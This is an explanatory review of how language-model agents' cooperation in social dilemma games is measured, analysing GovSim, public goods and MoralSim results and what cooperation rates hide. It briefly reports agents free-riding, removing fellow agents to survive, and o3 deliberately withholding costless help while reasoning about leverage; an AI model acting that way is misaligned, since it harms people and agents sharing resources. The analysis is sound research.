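# Measuring how prosocial language-model agents are in social dilemmas, and what aggregate cooperation rates hide

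## The games, the agents and what a cooperation rate counts

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by contributing less or taking more, yet all are better off if everyone contributes or shows restraint. The textbook case is a fishing ground, where each boat does better with a larger catch, but the fish run out if every boat takes more. Economists and psychologists study these situations with small games with fixed rules that turn the players' choices into points or money. The most famous is the prisoner's dilemma, which dates to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

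In the last few years, researchers have had language models play social dilemma games. They mostly report the outcome as a cooperation rate, which is either the share of choices that are cooperative or the average share of the endowment that players contribute. Interpreting that rate requires knowing who the players are, what the payoffs are and exactly what the researchers count.

### The agents

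In these experiments, a language-model agent is a language model with a small program around it. Before each round, the program writes a prompt containing the rules of the game and a record of past rounds. The model replies in text, and the program extracts a move from the reply, calculates everyone's payoff and writes the next prompt. In an early example that Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, the prompt listed the payoffs for options A and B, with instructions to pretend to be human and reply with only the letter. Later experiments required or allowed longer replies. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had each agent justify its decision, and in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) let the model write what it liked and took the move from the last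 line.

A model typically remembers only what its next prompt contains, so the experimenter decides how much the agent knows about past rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the visible record from no rounds to eighty. Huynh and colleagues showed every past contribution but left out the running total, which the model had to add up. The experimenter also chooses the other players, which are often copies of the same model (self-play). Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used a different design in which the model never sees a round. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then write it as code, which played the game.

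The points are only numbers in a prompt. The model isn't paid, and whether it is meant to seek points at all depends on the prompt's wording. *The Memory Curse* told agents to aim for long-term rewards, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal. When an agent loses points by making a choice, that follows from the rules of the game and doesn't by itself show the agent's motives.

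People measure this behaviour because agents acting for different users have begun to draw on the same resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for merging code, each acting for its own user. In a blog post on the project, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) mention a DoorDash tool that already lets several people's agents fill one group cart. Willis and colleagues describe assistants that all call the same rate-limited online service. Each serves its user best by calling often, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents competing for a limited supply of cheap processor time. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging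 multiagent systems* (2026), such encounters will soon become more common. Researchers disagree about how well simple games represent these situations. Paliskara and colleagues object that game studies score points, whereas users care about tangible results. But Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, found that play in such games did predict how well teams of the same models worked under a shared budget.

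### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The canonical version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has the familiar values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give the agent these payoffs:

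| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The agent earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players reason this way and defect, they get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

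The ordering of the four payoffs does not guarantee that mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest total. Some authors therefore add the condition R ≥ (T + S)/2. The values above satisfy it, since 3 is more than 2.5. But the same 2026 paper also has a "harsh" version that raises T to 7 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. In that version, a defector and a cooperator earn 7 points between them, while two cooperators earn only 6. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma by the ordering, but an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives the pair a lower total than if it had defected.

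### The public goods game, one unit at a time

The public goods game takes any number of players. Each starts with an endowment of e tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number a, which is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players N, and pays it out in equal shares, including to those who put in nothing. If agent i contributes cᵢ, then

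payoff of agent i = e − cᵢ + (a/N) × (sum of all contributions)

The fraction a/N is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member receives from one unit put into the public good. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, define it as the ratio of benefit to cost when a player moves one token from a private account to the group's. The ratio is below 1 because a is smaller than N, so in a single round a player who cares only about their own tokens should contribute nothing. But the group earns most when everybody contributes everything, because a is larger than 1.

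With four players, an endowment of 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6 (the endowment and multiplier Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used), each player ends with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if all contribute everything. If three contribute everything and one keeps its tokens, the three end with 24 each and the one with 44.

Now follow a single unit. The marginal per capita return is 1.6/4 = 0.4, which is also the value in the main simulations of *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026). An agent that contributes one more unit gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back. Three numbers describe what it has done:

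- The *private effect* is the change in the agent's own payoff caused by its choice, with the others' choices held fixed. Here it is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.
- The *effect on others* is the change in the summed payoffs of the other members caused by that choice. Three members receive 0.4 each, which makes +1.2.
- The *group effect* is the private effect plus the effect on others. Here it is +0.6.

For any N and a, contributing one unit changes the contributor's own payoff by a/N − 1, the other players' combined payoff by (N − 1) × a/N, and the group's total payoff by a − 1.

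The marginal per capita return determines how much an agent loses by contributing a token, but the group's gain also depends on its size. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) varied the individual's return and the number of members separately. Later experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams included groups of 4 and groups of 100 at the same return of 0.30. At that return, a contributor loses 0.7 of a token for each token given, while the net gain to the whole group is 0.2 tokens in a group of 4 and 29 in a group of 100.

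The definition of the private effect holds the other agents' moves fixed, so it covers only how a move changes the agent's own payoff before anyone reacts. In a repeated game, the others may respond to a contribution by contributing themselves, or to a refusal by withdrawing, so an agent that contributes today may well come out ahead by the end.

### The commons game

In a commons game the players take from a shared stock, and whatever they leave regrows. Willis and colleagues use a simple version. With four players and a full stock of 16, an agent that shows restraint takes 2 (an eighth of the stock) and an agent that does not takes 4 (a quarter). If all four show restraint, they take 8 in total and the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If one of them takes 4 instead, only 6 remain and the stock recovers to 13.5. If all four take 4, the stock is gone and cannot regrow.

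The three effects are harder to calculate here because they arrive at different times. An agent that shows restraint gives up 2 points at once, but nobody benefits until the next round, so the calculation has to track the stock over later rounds and assume how the players will act. Suppose that many rounds remain and that everyone shows restraint from then on. After one oversized harvest, each of the four players loses about 0.7 points in total while the stock climbs back to 16. Avoiding that harvest therefore has a private effect of about −1.3 (the 2 points forgone, less the 0.7 saved), an effect on others of about +2.1 and a group effect of about +0.8. In the last round there are no later harvests to protect, so the agent still loses 2 points, the others gain nothing and the group effect is −2. This is why, in the calculations by Willis and colleagues, the group gets its best total when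 everyone shows restraint until the last round and then takes as much as the rules allow.

Some published games called "common-pool resource" games have no regrowth, including the one in Kumar and colleagues. In that game, ten players take tokens from a pool, and the experimenter triples what is left and divides it equally among them. An agent that leaves one token in the pool gives up 1, gets 0.3 back and adds 2.7 to the other nine players' combined payoff. Contributing one token has the same payoffs in the ten-agent public goods game of *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026). Anyone comparing results across papers should therefore check the payoff formula before relying on a game's name.

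### The cooperation rate

For yes-or-no choices the computation is a count. The experimenter designates one action in each game as the cooperative one, and

cooperation rate = cooperative choices ÷ all choices

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines its cooperation rate as the fraction of decisions that take the game's designated cooperative action. For example, four agents playing ten rounds make 40 decisions, and if 26 of those decisions are cooperative, the rate is 65%.

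For graded contributions, the cooperation rate is the average contribution divided by the endowment. If four agents each have 20 tokens and contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0, they have put in 40 of 80 tokens, so the rate is 50%. Researchers often report the average in tokens instead of the rate. In a commons game they may report the average amount taken, in which case a lower number means more cooperation.

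To calculate a cooperation rate, researchers must decide whether to count replies that give no clear answer. Lu and colleagues mention that about 28% of the model's responses in the early prisoner's dilemma experiment were of this kind. Suppose an agent gives 100 replies, of which 54 cooperate, 18 defect and 28 are unclear. Its cooperation rate is 75% if the unclear replies are excluded and 54% if they are included.

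Neither formula uses payoffs, so T, R, P, S, a and N do not appear. Each row of the following table describes one cooperative choice in a game defined above, and each adds exactly one to the numerator.

| One cooperative choice | Private effect | Effect on others | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 players, a = 1.6, one unit | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Public goods, 10 players, a = 3, one unit | −0.7 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
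| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, other player cooperates | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, other player defects | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 7, other player cooperates | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Commons, full stock, many rounds left | about −1.3 | about +2.1 | about +0.8 |
| Commons, last round | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Points are worth different amounts in different games, so readers can compare the signs and the proportions within each row across games, but can't directly compare the sizes. In two of the seven rows, the "cooperative" choice leaves the group with less.

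In a public goods game with one fixed set of payoffs, the cooperation rate determines the agents' average payoff, which is e × (1 + (a − 1) × rate). If e is 20, a is 1.6 and the rate is 50%, the agents averaged 26 tokens. Liu, Du and colleagues make the same point about two of their games. However, a rate averaged over several payoff settings, like their overall figures, doesn't determine the average payoff. Even within a single setting, the same rate can produce different payoffs in some games. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If one always cooperates and the other always defects, their joint rate is 50% and they earn 5 points a round between them. If both cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, the rate is still 50%, but they average 4 points a round between them.

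A cooperation rate thus doesn't separate how much payoff the agent gave up, how much its choice gave the others, and how much the group gained.

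## How to read a published cooperation rate

Three of the best-known studies of language models in social dilemmas each report a different kind of number. GovSim's headline figure is the share of simulations in which a common resource lasted to the end. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports average contributions to a public good, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* reports how often a model gave up its points in a single choice. People quote all three as measures of how cooperative models are, and the last two as evidence that reasoning makes models selfish. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the researchers counted and what they told the models to do.

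### GovSim: how often the resource lasted

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a commons game called GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five copies of one model play fishermen at a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month all five privately choose a catch, then learn who caught what and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Starting from a full lake, the five can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a common pasture and factory owners who pollute a river.

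The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 53.3%, which is the source of the often-quoted result that no model got above 54%. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource within a month or two. But 53.3% is 8 runs out of 15, five for each story, and the three best models did well in different places:

| Runs that lasted 12 months | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate |
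|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |

The stock follows the same equation in every column, so the differences must come from the stories and, with so few runs, from chance. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to track, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass.

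Survival is also a poor measure of how well the group did. In the fishery, the fish stock survived every run with both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, but the GPT-4-turbo agents caught an average of 109 tons each over the year and the GPT-4o agents only 71, out of the 120 that GovSim treats as the maximum. Each GPT-4o agent took about 6 tons a month when it could have taken 10. If all five agents take 6 tons from a full lake, 70 remain, and the stock would double to 140 if it were not capped at 100. If one of them takes 10 instead, 66 remain and the lake still refills. Giving up those 4 tons therefore has a private effect of −4 and no effect on others, which makes it the commons version of a wasted contribution.

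GovSim has a separate efficiency measure that does show this difference (91% against 59%). Piatti and colleagues reported six measures in all because they thought no single number could describe a game of this kind. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines GovSim's measures into one weighted score, with most of the weight on survival and on avoiding overuse.

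A low survival rate isn't evidence of selfishness either. In the instructions, each fisherman's goal is to optimize his own income over many months. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each instead of a possible 120, so they do badly on that goal too. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to poor foresight. They found that models that scored better on separate tests of the resource arithmetic also survived longer. When they added one sentence to the agents' memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, average survival rose by four months.

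The added sentence, called "universalization" after the moral question "What if everybody does that?", also gives the model the sustainable catch as a number, so the improvement may come as much from the arithmetic as from the moral idea. With the sentence added, GPT-4o's survival rate in the fishery stayed at 100% while its catch rose from 71 to 117 tons, which suggests that it had previously lacked a reliable estimate of how much it could safely take.

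Later runs give higher figures for some models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. They then kept the game's mathematical structure but changed the story to housemates who must clear away trash. GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models that had failed in the fishing version lasted all 12 months in this one.

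Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery where an agent that can't cover seven units a month drops out permanently. With plentiful fish and no power to make laws, the agents kept the fishery going in 29 of 40 runs (72.5%), but at least one agent starved in 8 of those 29 runs. The 72.5% can't be compared directly with the 53.3% because the rules differ from the original and the figure pools all eight models.

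### *Corrupted by Reasoning*: what they gave and what they earned

The public goods game in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also lets agents choose their group. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups, called institutions, and then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that institution's pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared only among that institution's members. In the "sanctioning" institution, members can then spend tokens on each other from a second allowance of 20. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3. The other institution has no reward or punishment stage.

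This choice changes how much an agent gets back for each token it contributes. The return is 0.23 tokens when all seven agents are in one institution and 0.8 when there are two members. An agent alone in its institution gets back 1.6, so contributing is profitable. The published average contribution pools all of these situations.

The researchers compared ordinary chat models, which they call traditional, with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last column follows from the payoff formula. If nobody punished anyone, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution.

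| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
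| o1-mini | 27% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

The four traditional models contributed the most and the five reasoning entries the least, which is the paper's main finding. The payoffs are in a different order. GPT-4o earned the most while contributing a quarter less than Llama. The high-effort o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned less, and both earned less than the 40 tokens that agents get if nobody contributes or punishes. Punishment explains this, because each punishment token destroys four (one from the punisher and three from the target), while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) makes the same point about people. Punishment costs both the punisher and the target, so higher contributions don't necessarily leave the group better off.

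Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that traditional models consistently did better than reasoning models on contributions and payoffs. This is true for contributions, but GPT-4o-mini, a traditional model, had lower payoffs than three of the five reasoning entries.

Nor do the reasoning models all behave alike. The researchers describe four patterns over time:

- The four traditional models settled into high contributions and mostly chose the sanctioning institution.
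- o1-mini's contributions declined towards zero.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort gave about half its tokens round after round.
- o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini swung between giving and withholding, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

The paper's subtitle, *Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders in Public Goods Games*, describes o1-mini fairly well, since it gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. But it describes medium-effort o3-mini poorly, since that model never gave so little and always joined the sanctioning institution. Contributions by o3-mini also rose with the amount of reasoning, from 46% to 55% to 63%.

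The researchers inferred motives from the explanations that agents wrote beside their decisions, which GPT-4o sorted into 15 categories. The cooperative models cited a wish to foster cooperation in 92% of their contribution decisions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. The paper uses this difference to contrast prosocial motives with self-interested calculation. But the same classifier found payoff maximization in 84% of the cooperative models' justifications for contributing, and in 94% of both groups' justifications for their choice of institution. In a passage presented as typical, Llama contributed everything to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". If all seven agents share the pool, Llama is wrong about its own payoff, because it gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes, though it also mentioned rewards that other agents might give it. The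 cooperation rate doesn't distinguish an agent that contributes because it has misread the payoffs from one that contributes out of generosity.

### *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*: one choice at a time

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a simpler game and a cleaner comparison. Each of four players has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them all. The experimenters double the contributions and split them equally among all four. A player who contributes loses a net 50 points, gives the other three 150 between them and adds 100 to the group's total.

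GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-off trials when asked to answer directly. When it had to write out its reasoning in steps first, the rate fell, reaching 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%. The model was the same throughout, so the changes in procedure must have caused the drops.

They then ran six games on four pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model without explicit reasoning and a counterpart with it. Two of the six are social dilemmas in the sense used here:

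| Cooperative choices out of 100, without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In the third "cooperation" game, the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner. What it gives is exactly what the partner receives, so the group effect is zero. The remaining three games measure punishment, and in them the supposedly prosocial act makes the total smaller. In two of them, for example, the model can pay 6 points to remove 30 from someone who behaved badly, which leaves the players with 36 points fewer. A single statement that reasoning models are "less prosocial" across all six games would therefore combine acts that enlarge the total, leave it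 alone and shrink it. (The punishment results were in any case mixed: DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning versions punished more in some games and less in others.)

Li and Shirado had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points and groups of o1 earned 740. Under a single payoff rule, a group's earnings follow directly from its cooperation rate, so these totals are not separate evidence that reasoning harms the group. Four players who always contribute earn 4,000 points more over ten rounds than four who keep everything. If the published earnings are gains of this kind, they correspond to cooperation rates of 98% and 18.5%, which fits the near-total cooperation and the roughly 20% that the paper reports. The mixed groups are more informative, because o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, while groups with more o1 agents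 earned less overall.

"Greed" is an interpretation of these results. Li and Shirado observe that o1 didn't go out of its way to harm anyone and only withdrew from efforts that would lower its own payoff. They speculate that reasoning techniques retain zero-sum assumptions from their origins in poker-playing programs, but they didn't test this in any of their experiments.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

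The two studies support the narrower claim that, in these games, most reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 contributed less than comparable models without reasoning. Even this has large exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated in the first place. Cooperation rates can also be low without explicit reasoning. Liu and colleagues turned it off and found that, in one of their games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% when given one past round to 25% when given eighty.

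Calling a model selfish makes the further claim that it prefers its own points to the group's when it could have aimed at either. Neither study told the models what to aim at. Li and Shirado's prompt describes the options and adds that everything else, including "preferable strategies", is uncertain. The prompt in *Corrupted by Reasoning* shows each agent its own running total, and the sample record of past rounds includes the agent's rank. A player given only rules, a score and a rank will naturally assume that the aim is to score. In one of GPT-4o's five-step chains, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", an aim the prompt had not mentioned.

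Reasoning may instead have helped the models work out the payoffs, and they then filled in the missing goal with the usual one for games. If so, some of the high rates without reasoning came from models that chose the cooperative-sounding option without calculating anything. Llama's contributions fit this explanation well. It gave 94% of its tokens at a multiplier of 1.6, and the same share in single runs at 1.2 and 2.5, although the group's gain per token rose from 0.2 at the lowest multiplier to 1.5 at the highest.

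de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide a more direct check. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they gave models a "harmony game", in which cooperating pays the agent more whatever the partner does. Selfish and generous agents alike should cooperate every time. The newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) came close to this, and the older models without reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did not. The older models were evidently responding to something other than the payoffs. The two generations also differ in training data and size, as de Melo and colleagues point out, so the improvement may not be due to reasoning alone. And since both kinds of agent cooperate in a harmony game, it can't show which kind the newer models are.

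Some evidence points the other way. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping another, and found that OpenAI's o3 and some other models still withheld help. In their private notes, these models wrote a lot about leverage and bargaining positions. The paper concludes that they understood the cooperative objective and held back deliberately, though it concedes that the notes may be rationalizations of the choice rather than its cause. Longer deliberation doesn't have to mean more self-interest. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), later training checkpoints deliberated more and coordinated less, but they talked more about the safe option and no more about their own interests.

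The obvious experiment is to run one game with three prompts, one asking for the highest personal total, one asking for the highest group total and one stating no goal. If a reasoning model contributes fully when asked to maximize the group's total, then its low rate when given no goal came from the goal it assumed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* unintentionally includes something close to this. As a robustness check, the researchers rewrote the rules as a story about a community project, and the new text asked agents to consider what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". The share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers concluded that the framing made no significant difference. A single run in which most of the wording changed proves little, but a drop of a third is a reason to do the experiment properly.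 Neither study establishes that reasoning makes models selfish.

Cooperation doesn't fall steadily as newer models get better at reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers, with cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.5% for its thinking version, a much smaller gap than we would expect if reasoning itself caused free-riding.

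### Questions to ask about any rate

1. Which game was it, and with what parameters? Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and 8.3% of the time in the 25-model comparison. In the first, it made a single choice, and the cooperative option was to "give 100 points to your partner". In the second, it played repeated games whose options had arbitrary letters for names. Without the payoffs and the wording, neither figure is usable.

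2. Who were the partners? Curvo and colleagues also ran the GovSim fishery with mixed groups. A GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, heard their objections and cut back, and the lake lasted 12 months in every run. When four GPT-4o-mini agents shared the lake with one DeepSeek-V3, it collapsed within a month or two. A rate from self-play describes a group of clones.

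3. Which rounds does the rate cover, and did the agents know when the game would end? In the 25-model comparison, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through the ninth and dropped to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. An average over ten rounds conceals the difference, which matters a great deal to anyone whose last dealing with an agent is the important one.

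4. What goal did the prompt state? The answer should come from the full prompt and not from a summary in the paper, because small additions can have large effects. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the fishery. Depending on one sentence of framing, between 2.5% and 91% voted for it.

5. Which conditions went into the average? Rehm also ran a fishery that could not feed all five agents. Two changes each raised the share of runs that reached the end without starvation to 27.5%, which is 11 runs out of 40. One change was to let the agents reason at length, and in all 11 of those runs they survived by removing members. The other was to give them a stocked treasury, and in 10 of those 11 runs they shared it out and kept everyone.

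## How to read a published morality rate

A morality score is a cooperation rate from a scenario that presents the cooperative option as the ethical one. For example, the agent may choose between honoring a contract and breaking it, instead of between "cooperate" and "defect". The best-known test of this kind is MoralSim (Moral Behavior in Social Dilemma Simulation), which Backmann and colleagues published in 2025. Its scores run from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and they look like a ranking of how morally the models behave.

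### The test

The model plays a businessman called John, and the other player is called Kate. They play either a prisoner's dilemma or a two-player public goods game. Each game has a neutral version and three moral ones:

- *Contractual reporting.* John and Kate are partners who have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. John can report less than he earned.
- *Green production.* They are competitors who sell a household cleaner as environmentally safe. John can use a cheaper, harmful formula or underpay for refining the chemicals.
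- *Privacy protection.* They are competitors who develop language models. John can train on scraped emails and private chats or underpay into a fund that protects users' privacy.

In the main experiment, Kate is a scripted partner who either always cooperates or always defects. Half of the runs add a survival condition, under which John goes bankrupt if he ends any month with less than 20. There are 32 combinations of game, setting, opponent and survival condition, and each model played each one five times. The morality score is the share of months in which the agent chose the ethical option. In the public goods game, it is instead the average share of the required amount that the agent paid.

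All nine models date from 2024 or the first months of 2025:

| Model | Morality score, neutral | Morality score, moral settings | Relative payoff, moral settings | Last two columns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% | 100.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3% | 98.0 |
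| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% | 99.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 68.6% | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 76.1% | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% | 98.8 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% | 99.4 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral settings, but GPT-4o's rate rose by 48 points and Claude's by only 22, so Claude fell from first in the neutral games to third in the moral ones. The headline score combines how much a model cooperates anyway with how much it responds to the moral story. Isolating the response requires changing the words while keeping the payoffs the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a pair of prompts that do this for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. One labels the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other describes them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for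 personal gain. Both instruct the agent to maximize its points.

GPT-4o's high score may also be partly due to insensitivity to payoffs. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that the model responded only weakly to incentives in standard economic games.

### Why the payoff column adds nothing

Backmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in which cooperation rises in the moral settings and relative payoffs fall as a result. However, the second number follows from the first by arithmetic. The relative payoff places the agent's earnings on a scale from 0, the least it could have earned given Kate's move, to 1, the most it could have earned:

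relative payoff = (earnings − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a player the higher payoff, each defection scores 1 and each cooperative choice scores 0. The average score is therefore the share of defections, which equals one minus the morality score.

In the public goods game, an agent that has E and contributes c ends with E − c + (a/N) × c, plus its share of Kate's contribution. With a/N below 1, it earns the most at c = 0 and the least at c = E. Kate's share cancels out in both subtractions, which leaves

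relative payoff = (1 − a/N) × (E − c) / ((1 − a/N) × E) = 1 − c/E

and c/E is the morality score for that month.

The published averages fit this closely. Across the nine models, in both neutral and moral settings, the two numbers add up to between 98.0 and 100.7. Small differences from 100 would arise if the payoff average gave more weight to months with more money at stake. Qwen never cooperated in the neutral games, and its relative payoff there is exactly 100%, even though half of its opponents always defected and left it with far less than it could have earned from a cooperator.

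The two columns therefore give the same information. The factor (1 − a/N), which is the cost of contributing one unit, also cancels, so the relative payoff would be the same if cooperation cost ten times as much. Kate's earnings aren't in the formula, and neither column measures what the pair gained.

### The privacy scenario in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the privacy setting, a certain number of people want to sign up for an AI service each month, and each is worth 1 unit to the company they choose. The number varies, but suppose it is 100. The companies then earn:

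| | Kate respects privacy | Kate violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| John respects privacy | John 50, Kate 50 | John 25, Kate 75 |
| John violates privacy | John 75, Kate 25 | John 30, Kate 30 |

If Kate respects privacy, John gives up 25 by doing the same, Kate gains 25, and the joint total stays at 100. If Kate violates privacy, John gives up only 5 by respecting it, while Kate's earnings rise from 30 to 75 and the joint total rises by 40. The morality score counts each choice as one moral act, and the relative payoff is 0 in both cases.

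This affects comparisons between models. Without the threat of bankruptcy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected privacy in every month against the respectful Kate and in 25% of months against the violating one, an average of 62.5%. GPT-4o's rates were 40% and 75%, an average of 57.5%. With 100 users a month, Claude would have given up about 13 units a month and added 5 to the joint total, and GPT-4o would have given up about 7 and added 15. Claude has the slightly higher score, but it paid almost twice as much and the two companies gained a third as much. (With five runs per combination these rates are rough. GPT-4o's 40% comes from two runs in which it always respected privacy and three in which it never did.)

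In the public goods versions of the three moral settings, the two players split their total contributions equally with nothing added, so the multiplier a is 1 and the marginal per capita return is 0.5. Each unit John contributes lowers his payoff by 0.5 and raises Kate's by 0.5. The pair earns the same whether both contribute or neither does, so this isn't strictly a social dilemma. Models nevertheless scored much higher here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over the moral settings, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in the public goods game and 57% in the prisoner's dilemma, and o3-mini scored 77% and 16%.

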